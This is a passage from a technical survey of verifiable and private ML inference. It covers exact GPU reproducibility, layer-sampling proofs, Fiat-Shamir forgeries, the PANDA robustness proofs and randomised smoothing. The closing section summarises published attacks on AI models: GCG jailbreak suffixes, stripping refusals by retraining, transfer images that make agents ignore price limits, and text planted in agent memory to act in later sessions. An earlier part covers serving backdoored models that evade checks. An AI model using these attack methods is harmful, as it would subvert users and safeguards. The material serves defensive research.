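But most of the apparent randomness had a cause that the provider can record. With the same type of GPU, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together), repeated runs agreed to the last bit. The only exceptions came from certain routines for low-precision integer weights, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya therefore proposes that providers record these conditions and that verifiers demand exact equality. The verifier doesn't need the same GPU, because Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on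 ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding step. For one type of network block, it matched four Nvidia GPUs exactly.

Exact matching closes the channel in the outputs but does not reveal everything else the machine did. An extra request normally leaves a trace because it changes the batch size, which changes the rounding. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped mattering when the model was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some newer software removes its effect. In either case, an unreported request would not change the rounding in the declared ones. Exact matching also requires the verifier to have the exact weights, so customers of a secret model cannot use it.

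*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tolerance but sets it separately for each operation in the network. A provider posts its result, and anyone who reruns the model and gets too different a result can challenge the provider within a fixed period. The two sides then divide the computation into pieces, find the first piece on which they disagree, and divide that piece again. With ten pieces a round, three rounds narrow 1,000 operations to one.

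Yao and colleagues tried two ways of judging that last operation. One uses the largest rounding error the floating-point standard permits. An honest provider always passes, but the limit is loose, and up to 2.4% of their attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. The other uses errors measured on four kinds of GPU. These thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models and similar networks, and no attack succeeded, even when the researchers relaxed them by a factor of three. The measured thresholds require more trust, because a committee applies them by vote and most of its members must be honest. The evidence for them also comes from attacks the researchers designed themselves and ran on four well-known models. Jia and Rinard's work with CROWN suggests that a network built to amplify rounding errors would be a harder test.

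A customer can also check a provider by hiding test tokens in a prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider computes on encrypted text and cannot tell the three test tokens from the rest. The customer compares the model's scores at those three positions with scores that a trusted party computed in advance. The distance between them is the sum of the absolute differences over the whole vocabulary. Rounding in honest runs produced distances of up to 10.9. The smallest distance from any cheat in the comparison was 471, for one extra training step, so Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20.

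The cheats compared in the study all disturb many scores at once, so this margin does not rule out a cheat that changes only one. Suppose a provider raises one token's score by 3 at every position and changes nothing else. This adds 9 to the distance, and rounding noise for the Llama models in the study adds at most about 4, so the total stays below 15. Yet the odds of the model choosing that token rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. The customer could catch this by also limiting the difference in any single score.

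### Checking only some layers

NanoZK avoids tolerances because its proofs are exact for the integer version of the model. Each layer gets its own proof that its output follows from its input and the committed weights, and a chain of commitments links each layer to the next. If the verifier checks every layer, the chance of accepting a false result is about 3 in 10³⁷. Wang estimates that the proofs for the 12-layer GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes to produce one after another and 6 minutes to check. Larger models would take longer, so an auditor may want to check only some layers and would then have to trust the provider about the rest.

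Wang suggests checking the most sensitive layers first, using Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in a layer's weights affect the model's predictions. Checking half of GPT-2's layers this way covers 64.7% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random choice. The scores also predict fairly well how much damage random noise in a layer does. But a cheating provider, rather than adding random noise, can compute the same ranking and tamper with a layer near the bottom. Computing the ranking requires the weights, so an auditor who has only a commitment would have to get the ranking from the provider.

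Random selection doesn't have this weakness. If the auditor checks 4 of 80 layers and the provider has altered one, the chance of catching it is 4/80, or 5%. Over r queries with a fresh selection each time, the chance is

1 − (1 − 4/80)^r,

which reaches 95% at r = 60. The figures rise quickly if the provider alters more layers.

| Layers altered, out of 80 | Caught on a single query | Caught within 60 queries |
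|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 19% | More than 99.9% |
| 20 | 69% | More than 99.9% |
| 80 (a different model) | 100% | 100% |

A provider that replaces its model to save money alters most layers on most queries, so sampling layers catches it almost immediately. An attacker who wants to change one medical diagnosis needs to cheat only once, perhaps in a single layer, and escapes detection 95% of the time. To catch that attacker with 95% probability, the auditor would have to check 76 of the 80 layers, so sampling would save hardly any work.

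A fine can make up for a low detection rate if the provider only cares about money. At a 5% detection rate, cheating becomes unprofitable once the fine is more than 19 times the gain. That may deter a provider from cheating to cut costs, but one falsified decision can be worth a great deal, and an intruder who has broken into the server will not pay the fine.

Wang stresses that a provider who knows before committing which layers will be checked can tamper with the others undetected, and recommends deriving the selection from a hash of the commitments. But the commitments contain fresh random numbers, so a provider can compute the hash in private and start again with new random numbers if the hash selects the altered layer. One or two attempts are almost always enough, so the 95% figure for 60 queries no longer holds. To prevent this, the verifier can pick the layers after receiving the commitments,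 or both sides can use a public source of randomness that nobody could have predicted.

### Sampled paths and models that rarely differ

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check even less of the computation. Their provider records the value of every neuron, which together make up the *execution trace*, and commits to the whole list. The verifier picks a random output neuron and asks for its value and the values of all the neurons that feed into it. For neuron j, the verifier then tests whether

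a_j = φ(Σᵢ w_ij a_i),

where the a's are the claimed values, the w's are the committed weights and φ is the activation function. Next, the verifier picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the test, until the path reaches the input. The authors first considered testing neurons scattered over the network. They found that the traces of different models tend to diverge only in late layers, so a random test in an early layer often passes.

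Producing the proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the verifier sees some of the weights and internal values, and the guarantee is much weaker than ordinary soundness. Under this guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call *other-model soundness*, the client can detect a provider who used a model that behaves substantially differently from the right one. It rests on *trace separation*, the idea that two models with sufficiently different outputs must also have different internal values. In experiments with the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, the test always distinguished models that behaved very differently.

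A provider might also fabricate a trace instead of running another model. The test detects this only if the random path passes through an inconsistent neuron. If the provider could confine the inconsistency to one neuron in a fully connected layer of 4,096, about one path in 4,096 would pass through it. The researchers conjecture that useful false traces are hard to construct. The natural strategies they tried all failed, but those failures don't prove the conjecture.

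Trace separation offers little protection against a model that differs only on rare inputs. Suppose a provider commits to a clean model but serves a copy with a backdoor whose trigger occurs once in a million queries. The two models behave almost identically on average over ordinary queries, so they are not "functionally dissimilar" and other-model soundness does not apply. Their internal values may still differ because their weights do, but the theory guarantees different traces only when the outputs differ.

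When a query contains the trigger, the outputs differ and a path test might detect it, but only if someone tests that query. If auditors test 1% of all queries, they will test a triggered one about once in every 100 million queries. The person who sent the trigger probably wanted the altered answer and won't ask for a check. A full proof of inference is far stronger here, because the provider cannot prove the altered answer against the commitment to the clean model.

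Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol with two competing servers. If their answers differ, the client can find out which is right in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the model's size. This would catch even a single altered reply if one of the servers is honest. It requires running every query twice and giving a second operator the weights.

### Valid proofs of false statements

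Everything so far assumes that a full proof is sound. In the sumcheck protocol, soundness depends on the verifier choosing a random number r after the prover has sent its polynomial. In most published proofs, the prover instead computes r itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, a method known as the *Fiat-Shamir transform*. A cheating prover can't feasibly retry until it gets a favorable r, because the chance of one is too small, unlike when the hash selects 4 of 80 layers. However, the security argument is based on a hash function with truly random outputs, while a real hash function is a fixed program that anyone can run.

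Cryptographers had long known of artificial protocols that fail for this reason. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the problem also affects a standard protocol based on GKR, which applies sumcheck layer by layer and underlies several zkML systems, including zkGPT. They designed a circuit that computes the hash function itself and can therefore predict the supposedly random challenges. For any hash function, they could produce an accepted proof of a false statement about such a circuit. Given any circuit and any output, they could also build a second circuit that computes the same function but has an accepted proof of that output. Testing what a circuit does therefore isn't enough to show that proofs about it are trustworthy.

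The attacker needs some control over the circuit. If a public compiler produces it from a published architecture, the attacker has little opportunity to add a hash computation, but a provider who keeps the architecture secret has more freedom. One fix is to use a hash function too complex for the permitted circuits to compute. Another is to let a live verifier choose the challenges, but then the proof convinces only that verifier.

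Ordinary programming errors can be just as damaging. In 2026, Google announced that future quantum computers could break the cryptography behind cryptocurrencies with fewer resources than people had thought. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company backed the claim with a zero-knowledge proof so that others could verify the result without learning how to carry out the attack. Google wrote a program that simulates a secret quantum circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks the answers and counts the resources used. It then proved that the program had run successfully.

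About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of a fake circuit that appeared to outperform Google's, and Google's verification code accepted it (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). According to the proof, the circuit used no Toffoli gates, an especially resource-intensive operation, while Google's circuits used 2.1 million or more. It actually used almost six million, and no quantum computer could have run it because it broke a basic rule of quantum computing. Trail of Bits had found memory-safety and logic errors in Google's program. Google has since fixed them, and they do not affect its scientific claims.

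The cryptography worked correctly in this case, because the program did run on the secret input and output those numbers. A formally verified verifier, such as the Lean one for FlashProve, would also have accepted the forgery, because the mistake was in the program whose execution Google proved. An attacker could exploit a similar mistake in a program that checks a hidden model's accuracy or robustness. Zero knowledge also makes such a forgery hard to detect. Trail of Bits notes that its forged proof is cryptographically indistinguishable from a genuine one, and nobody can examine the hidden circuit to see what is wrong with it.

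Trail of Bits found the errors because Google had published its simulator with good documentation and instructions for producing proofs. A provider can publish the program that checks its model in the same way while keeping the weights secret. It should also assume that an attacker may have chosen the secret input. Google's program skipped some safety checks on that input, presumably because each check adds to the computation needed for the proof. Fixing an error requires both correcting the program and rejecting proofs made under the old verification key. The forged proof used the same key as Google's original proofs, so anyone who still accepts that key will also accept the forgery.

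## Can a model owner prove robustness without revealing the weights?

The owner of the small linear classifier could bound the worst possible change to its score directly from the two weights. The owner of a neural network can also compute a bound in private, but then has to convince other people that it is correct. Zhong and colleagues designed PANDA for this purpose. It proves local robustness for networks with up to 2.9 million parameters, while the earlier zero-knowledge system for this task could handle only about 100. Commercial language models are many thousands of times larger than the largest of these networks.

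### The robustness statement

A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. Suppose it assigns the input x₀ to class c. The network is locally robust at x₀ for the radius ε if, for every other class t,

f_t(x) ≤ f_c(x) for every x whose coordinates all lie within ε of those of x₀,

where f_t and f_c are the scores of the two classes. For networks with ReLU activations, deciding whether this is true is NP-hard. In practice, the time an exact method needs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Fast tools therefore compute a bound that is always on the safe side but may be too pessimistic.

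A network with two neurons is enough to show the problem:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the network accepts an input when y is positive. At (1, 1), y is 2. An attacker may move each coordinate by at most e, where e is below 1. If x₁ is larger than x₂, the second ReLU passes its input on and y is 2x₂. Otherwise the second ReLU gives zero and y is x₁ + x₂. Neither coordinate can fall below 1 − e, so y is at least 2 − 2e in both cases. This is positive, so the network is robust at (1, 1) for every such e.

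This argument needed two cases, one for each state of the second ReLU. With n neurons that can change state, there may be 2ⁿ cases.

Interval arithmetic avoids case analysis by tracking the range of each neuron separately. The first neuron's output is at least 2 − 2e and the second's is at most 2e, so y is at least 2 − 4e. This bound is too pessimistic because the first neuron is lowest when x₁ is low and the second is highest when x₁ is high, so the two extremes cannot occur together.

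### Bounding a network with straight lines

CROWN, an algorithm from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), does better by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. It replaces every activation function with a straight line above it and another below it, and then works backwards from the output. On the two-neuron network it takes four steps:

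1. It finds the range of each neuron's input. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 2 − 2e and 2 + 2e, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −2e and 2e.
2. It picks the lines. The sum is always positive, so the first ReLU simply passes it on. The difference can have either sign, so CROWN draws a line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (−2e, 0) and (2e, 2e). The graph lies below this line, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + e.
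3. It substitutes the lines into the output: y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − e = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − e.
4. It puts in the worst values of x₁ and x₂. Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at x₁ = x₂ = 1 − e, and CROWN concludes that y ≥ 2 − 3e.

The result is lower than the true minimum by e. At the worst point, x₁ − x₂ is zero, which is where the line is furthest above the ReLU.

| e | True minimum of y | CROWN's bound | Interval arithmetic |
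|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

At e = 0.7 the output stays positive whatever the attacker does, but CROWN cannot certify this. A negative bound therefore doesn't show that a network is vulnerable. Splitting the problem into the two cases would give the exact answer here. Some successors of CROWN split individual neurons in this way, but each split adds computation.

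In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the layer being bounded, alternately replacing activation functions with their upper or lower lines and substituting the previous layer's weights. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. The lines depend on each neuron's range, so CROWN has to bound the layers in order, starting with the first, and run a new backward pass for each. For m layers of n neurons, the work grows in proportion to m²n³.

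### Computing the bounds outside the proof

The verifier only needs to know that the lines are valid and that the bounds follow from them, so it would be wasteful for PANDA to prove every operation that CROWN performs, including the search for good lines.

The prover and verifier first agree on the input, the radius, the architecture and the claim. The prover then runs an integer version of CROWN privately, commits to the weights and all the intermediate results, and proves that they are consistent with each other. As in a proof of inference, lookups handle steps that do not translate directly into equations, such as splitting a matrix into its positive and negative entries. Finally, the prover shows that the last bound satisfies the claim. For the two-neuron network at e = 0.6, the hidden bound would be 0.2, and the verifier would learn only that it is not negative.

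The hard part is proving that a line stays above an activation function over a whole interval, because a line that passes a check at a thousand points could still fall below the function between two of them.

For ReLU, the prover only has to show that the upper line meets the graph at both ends of the interval, because the graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. For the lower line, PANDA uses either zero or z, and neither is ever above ReLU(z).

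Zhong and colleagues show that for S-shaped functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, checking four points is enough to verify a proposed upper line. Let σ be the function, h(z) = az + b the line, and [l, u] the interval. The gap h(z) − σ(z) is smallest either at an end of the interval or at a point inside it where σ′(z) = a. The slope of σ rises to a single peak and then falls, so it equals a at no more than two points, z₁ on the left and z₂ on the right. If the gap is not negative at l, u, z₁ and z₂, it is not negative anywhere in the interval.

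A dishonest prover might propose the line 0.5z + 0.1 for tanh between −2 and 2. Tanh has the same slope as this line, 0.5, at about z = −0.88 and z = 0.88.

| Point | tanh | 0.5z + 0.1 | 0.5z + 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.964 | −0.900 | −0.730 |
| −0.88 | −0.707 | −0.341 | −0.171 |
| 0.88 | 0.707 | 0.541 | 0.711 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.100 | 1.270 |

The proposed line passes at both ends but fails at 0.88, where it is below the curve. Raising it to 0.5z + 0.27 makes it valid.

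Secrecy causes a further complication. If z₂ lies outside the interval, a valid line may be below the curve there without any harm. But the prover can't tell the verifier to skip that point, because this would reveal something about the interval, which depends on the weights. PANDA instead checks that

(u − z₂)(h(z₂) − σ(z₂)) ≥ 0.

If z₂ is less than u, the first factor is positive and the line must be on or above the curve. If z₂ is greater than u, the first factor is negative and the line must be on or below the curve. The second requirement rejects some valid lines, but the ones CROWN chooses always meet it. The same check therefore works in every case without revealing which one applies.

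### What a proof costs

Zhong and colleagues measured PANDA on a single processor core, mostly with networks that recognise handwritten digits.

| Hidden layers | Activation | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 neurons | ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.00013 s |
| 2 of 1,024 | ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 0.22 s |
| 3 of 1,024 | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
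| 3 of 1,024 | tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

For the larger networks, proving takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running CROWN, and checking the proof takes 20 to 50 times as long. If the weights were public, a customer would be better off running CROWN, so the extra computation serves only to keep the weights secret. Proving takes 23 seconds even for the smallest network because lookups have a large fixed overhead. Lookups take up about 97% of the proving time for the tiny networks and about 62% for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

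As a network gets deeper, proving time grows faster than the number of weights because every layer needs its own backward pass. Adding the third layer of 1,024 neurons increased the number of weights by a little over half but more than doubled the proving time.

Each proof covers one input and one radius. Certifying 10,000 inputs on the largest ReLU network would take about 26 core-days. The proofs would occupy 170 GB, and checking them would take 27 hours on one core. Running CROWN without the proofs would take about 75 minutes. A company could spread the proving over many machines, so the proving time is not prohibitive for a network of this size.

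### What a customer can do with a certificate

An owner can publish certificates only for inputs where the model does well, as Zhong and colleagues warn. As with a benchmark, the remedy is for somebody to draw the inputs at random after the commitment. With 10,000 inputs, the share that the model classifies correctly and PANDA certifies has a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points, the same as a proved accuracy score. Unlike that score, it also covers every change to an input within the radius. With 500 inputs, proving takes only 1.3 core-days, but the margin rises to 8.3 points.

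A certificate for the customer's own query could be even more useful. Suppose an attacker changed a scan by at most ε per pixel before the hospital sent it. The hospital has only the altered scan, but if every input within ε of it receives the same prediction, then the original does too, and the attack did not change the answer. The doctored input (0.6, 1.4), which flipped the linear classifier's decision, scores only −0.2, so no provider could prove it robust to changes of 0.4. The customer would get a valid proof of inference but no robustness certificate, which would be a reason to re-examine the input.

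A missing certificate is weak evidence of tampering, though, because some inputs that nobody tampered with also fail to get one. In a test with text classifiers, CROWN certified 54 of 100 queries for a model that sorts medical questions by risk, but only 3 of 100 for one that tells people from robots. Some of the uncertified queries may have been vulnerable, and others may have been robust even though CROWN's linear bounds could not prove it.

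A robust prediction can also be wrong. For example, a model that labels every scan healthy is perfectly robust. A certificate covers only changes within the stated distance. A sticker on a road sign, or a backdoor trigger of a few white pixels, changes a small part of the image by a large amount, so it can lie far outside a radius that allows every pixel to change slightly.

### What PANDA does not yet establish

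PANDA's design hides the weights, but the program that produced these timings does not. For simplicity, Zhong and colleagues built the program from versions of the component protocols that are not zero-knowledge, and they warn against using it to protect a confidential model. They expect the zero-knowledge versions to slow the prover by only a small constant factor, but they haven't measured this. Both the design and the program reveal the architecture, though an owner could disguise the exact sizes by adding dummy layers and weights.

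Rounding is a more serious problem for the customer. A PANDA proof shows that an integer calculation gave the claimed result. This establishes that the integer network is robust only if rounding never makes a bound too optimistic, and nobody has proved that. PANDA rounds down whenever it rescales a number, which is unsafe for an upper bound because it can make the bound too low.

The evidence so far comes from comparing PANDA's bounds with CROWN's. With 14 bits of precision, the bounds differed by less than 0.3% for ReLU networks and by up to 6.3% for tanh networks. The researchers ran PANDA only on inputs that CROWN had already certified, and PANDA certified all of them. The experiment could therefore show whether PANDA fails to certify inputs that CROWN certifies, but not whether it wrongly certifies other inputs.

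CROWN's conservative bounds provide some protection against rounding errors. If e is slightly above two thirds in the two-neuron network, a rounding error might turn a negative bound into a positive one, but the certified claim would still be true. A malicious owner can remove this protection by designing a network in which no ReLU changes state within the radius. CROWN's bound is then exact, so a small rounding error can cause a false claim to be certified. Jia and Rinard made CROWN give wrong results, which suggests that this risk is real.

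According to Zhong and colleagues, Azkaban, another system from 2026, uses fixed-point interval analysis to guarantee that rounding during quantisation cannot make a certificate unsound. Its method, DeepZono, also replaces activation functions with linear bounds, and on the two-neuron network it gives the same result as CROWN, 2 − 3e. PANDA is faster and has much smaller proofs, so an owner must currently choose between speed and a full guarantee. Zhong and colleagues suggest adapting Azkaban's analysis to PANDA.

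### Other ways to keep the weights private

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) addresses the closely related problem of proving that a hidden model treats people fairly, which involves showing that its decision stays the same when certain characteristics change. FairProof goes through the possible states of the ReLUs, so its proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

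On FairProof's own example, a network of about 100 parameters, FairProof took 66 seconds to produce a proof and PANDA took 35. FairProof's proof was quicker to check and much smaller, at 19 KB compared with 4 MB for PANDA's. FairProof produced no proof for the digit classifier with 20 hidden neurons. After 32 minutes of preparation, four of five attempts exceeded a one-hour limit and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 GB. Zhong and colleagues had to rewrite part of FairProof for this comparison because its developers had not released all the code.

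PANDA's verifier has to know the input. A hospital that wants to keep a scan private from the model's owner needs a different approach, such as SecureCROWN, from *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026). The hospital and the owner run CROWN together using *two-party computation*, which splits each secret number into two random-looking shares that add up to it. A weight of 2 might become 907 for one side and −905 for the other. Each side can add shares on its own, but to multiply, they have to exchange masked values. At the end, the owner sends its share of the final bound to the hospital, which adds its own share to get the bound.

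Since neither side has all the numbers, neither can compute the lines privately and prove them afterwards, as PANDA's prover does. The two sides must carry out every step without learning which case applies to each neuron. They need division to compute the slopes of the lines, but even that is awkward in this setting. SecureCROWN therefore estimates 1/d by repeated multiplication, using the Newton-Raphson method, which replaces an estimate r with r(2 − dr). For d = 4, a first guess of 0.2 becomes 0.24 and then 0.2496. The estimates must be precise because small errors accumulate on the way back through the layers and can change the sign of a bound close to zero.

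SecureCROWN takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection, and supports only fully connected ReLU networks. It assumes that both sides follow the protocol and a trusted dealer supplies random numbers in advance. The first assumption is hard to accept when the owner's honesty is in doubt. A dishonest owner could enter the weights of a robust model and serve another one, and the hospital would have no proof to show a regulator. The hospital also learns the exact bound, which reveals more about the hidden model than a yes or no would.

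*FairZK* (2025) proves fairness rather than robustness, but it does not need a new proof for each input. Its proof uses the model's weights and summary information about the data, and took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. One component proves the *spectral norm* of a layer, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. The product of all the layers' norms is an upper limit on how fast the output can change anywhere, so the same component could in principle support a robustness guarantee for all inputs.

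This works surprisingly well on the two-neuron network. Each of its two layers has a spectral norm of √2, and ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the output changes at most twice as much as the input. Changing both coordinates by e moves the input a Euclidean distance of √2 · e. The output is therefore at least 2 − 2.83e, which is slightly better than CROWN's bound and just enough to certify e = 0.7. In a deep network, the product of the norms is usually so large that the guarantee is useless, unless the trainer has kept the norms small.

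### Certifying by majority vote

Randomised smoothing gets a certificate from many runs of the model and never looks at the weights, so it works for any architecture. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) gives the radius within which g's answer cannot change:

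R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is the probability that f gives its most common answer, A, on a noisy copy, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If f answers A on 99% of the copies, R is 2.33σ. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary 2.33σ from x, so that 1% of the copies fall on the other side. Moving x to the boundary splits the vote evenly. No classifier with the same vote shares can change its majority answer after a smaller move.

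Smoothing uses the vote shares to bound the effect of every small change, so it doesn't depend on random noise happening to produce an adversarial one, which is unlikely, as the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs showed. The certified distance R is much shorter than the noise. With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 coordinates, a typical noisy copy is about 10 away from the original, while R is normally below 0.4.

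The prover has to estimate p_A from a finite number of copies. If all n copies agree, the prover can claim with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). Proving the certificate requires a proof of inference for every copy. The table uses FlashProve's speed, about nine seconds for an input of 1,024 tokens, to estimate the proving time for a model with 17 billion active parameters.

| Copies, all in agreement | Certified radius | Proving time on one H100 |
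|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 16 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.6 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 26 hours |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 11 days |

Researchers often use 100,000 noisy copies of an input, because running a small model takes little compute. When each run needs a proof, 100 copies look like a better choice, because they give almost 40% of the certified radius with a thousandth of the work.

Smoothing could compete with PANDA on speed for small networks. At FlashProve's speed per parameter, 100,000 passes through PANDA's largest network would take well under a second on the GPU. The real time would be longer, since small networks have more activations per weight, but it might still be less than PANDA's 226 seconds on one core. But the guarantees differ. Smoothing limits the total Euclidean distance, so if an attacker changes all 784 pixels of a digit equally, a radius of R allows a change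 of only R/28 per pixel.

No zero-knowledge implementation of randomised smoothing seems to have appeared yet. The closest may be Han's (2025) undergraduate thesis at Emory University, *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*. It combined verifiable randomness with proofs of individual model runs, and could tell fair models from unfair ones in experiments on small synthetic networks. Random testing avoids the exponential work of exact methods, but without smoothing's majority vote and formula, it shows only how a model usually behaves near an input and can miss the exceptions an attacker will look for.

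### Who chooses the noise?

A prover who chooses the noise can certify a radius much larger than the true one. The prover can set all the noise to zero, so that f gives the same answer on 100,000 identical copies. Cheating is also possible with noise that looks random. Suppose f answers A on 60% of noisy copies, so that the true radius is 0.25σ. The prover can generate about 167,000 copies, discard the 67,000 on which f gives another answer, and prove inference on the rest. Every proof is valid, but the certified radius is 3.81σ, 15 times the true radius.

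The noise therefore has to come from a seed that the prover cannot influence or predict. The prover must also commit to the weights before learning the seed, because a trainer who knows the noise can fit the model to it. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) recommends drawing 100,000 noise samples once and reusing them for every image. This saves an honest developer some time, but an untrusted prover could search for inputs on which those samples give a misleading vote.

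As with the selection of layers, the seed can come from a live verifier or a public source. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes using NIST's randomness beacon, which publishes 512 random bits every minute. Mixing in bits from other sources protects against a dishonest beacon operator, since the result is random as long as one source is. The rules should also fix in advance which minute's output is used. Otherwise the prover can wait for a favourable one, and with 1,440 outputs a day, an error that occurs once in a thousand draws is likely to appear within 24 hours.

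*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) also relies on public, timestamped random bits for its proofs about hidden models, but notes that a hash function can replace those bits. For smoothing, the prover would hash its commitment to get the seed. It could then try new commitments until the noise made the model look more robust than it is, just as a cheating provider could when a hash selected which layers to check.

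Requiring a higher confidence level solves this problem. At 99.9% confidence, the chance of getting a radius that is too large is one in a thousand, so a few thousand retries may be enough to produce one. If the rules instead require that chance to be at most one in 10³⁰, retrying is no longer practical. With 100,000 copies in agreement, the certified radius falls only from 3.81σ to 3.20σ.

For 100,000 noisy copies of a 784-pixel image, the prover needs about 78 million random numbers, so a pseudorandom generator has to expand a much shorter seed. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* examines attacks on smoothing through such generators. The statement being proved should therefore specify a cryptographically secure generator, and the prover should have no influence over the choice.

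If the input and the seed are public, the verifier can generate the noisy copies itself, and the proof doesn't need to cover that step. If the input is secret, the proof has to show that the prover added the right noise. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022) found this simple for uniform random numbers but hard for exponentially distributed noise, which normally requires floating-point operations and rounding. Gaussian noise is similarly hard. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* offers a way around this, although it was written for ordinary computers. Its method draws uniform whole numbers and converts them into approximately Gaussian noise, with a known limit on the error. The certificates are practically as good as the usual ones, and proof systems need whole numbers anyway.

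The certificate covers only the voting classifier g, and the original model f may be as fragile as before. If a provider proves a radius for g but answers customers with a single run of f, the certificate doesn't protect those customers. To answer with g, the provider has to run f many times per query, and customers who don't trust the provider will want proofs of those runs too.

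## Does keeping the weights secret make a model harder to attack?

PANDA needs a great deal of extra computation to keep the weights hidden. Owners have commercial reasons to hide them, but many also expect secrecy to protect the model from attack. Secrecy gives some protection, but it is limited because attackers can do much of their work with other models or with the target's own outputs.

### What the weights are worth to an attacker

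An attacker who has the weights can compute the *gradient*, which shows whether raising or lowering each input value moves the score towards a wrong answer. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so the attacker can read it off directly. An attacker who sees only the scores can still find it by changing one input at a time, but for the earlier classifier with 10,000 inputs, this takes 10,001 queries.

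The provider of a hosted model can count queries and block suspicious accounts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack on language models, runs the model 512 times in each of 500 steps to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens. Those 256,000 runs would take more than eight months at a limit of 1,000 requests a day, but a downloaded copy has no such limit. Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, or run it without the classifiers that screen conversations. The provider of a hosted model can try to prevent both.

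Privacy is another reason to keep weights secret. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient records and cannot publish the weights, because they might reveal health information that US law protects. But Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) warn in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that black-box access also carries a significant risk of exposing training data, so hiding the weights does not fully solve the problem.

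### Attacks that start from another model

An attacker without the weights can prepare an attack on a *surrogate*, a model whose weights are available, and then try it on the target. An attack transfers if it works on both models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies the strictest version, in which the attacker sends the target no queries during preparation, so the provider has nothing to monitor until the finished attack arrives.

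*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested altered images meant to make AI agents ignore price limits. Images prepared on a single public model worked on GPT-4o 13 to 16% of the time. Preparing them on two models raised this to 41%, and adding more models only to 45%. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which aimed to stop students from cheating with AI, had less success with images meant to make chatbots choose one particular wrong answer. Its best configuration worked only 8.7% of the time on average across five GPT models.

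*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite using images prepared on public models, with success rates that fall as the criterion for success gets stricter. Success also depends on the surrogate, the model used to prepare the attack, but attackers can't easily tell in advance which surrogate will work. In tests on 68 defended image classifiers, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that a surrogate's own robustness was a poor guide to how well it would work.

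Attacks designed against one model vary in how well they work on another, from almost as well to not at all. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) studies attacks that plant text in an AI agent's memory to take effect in a later session. The researchers optimised the text against GPT-5-mini and reused it unchanged on GPT-5. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) describes images so distorted that only the network under attack still recognises them.

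| Attack | Success on the model it was made for | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text, agent searches its stored memories (*Trojan Hippo Bench*) | 80% | 70% |
| Planted text, agent keeps past sessions in its context | 60% | 35% |
| Planted text, agent uses the memory program Mem0 | 85% | 0% |
| Altered images, aimed at one image encoder (*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*) | 82% | 39–52% |
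| Images for one network only (*A New Type of Adversarial Examples*) | Over 80% | Under 4% |

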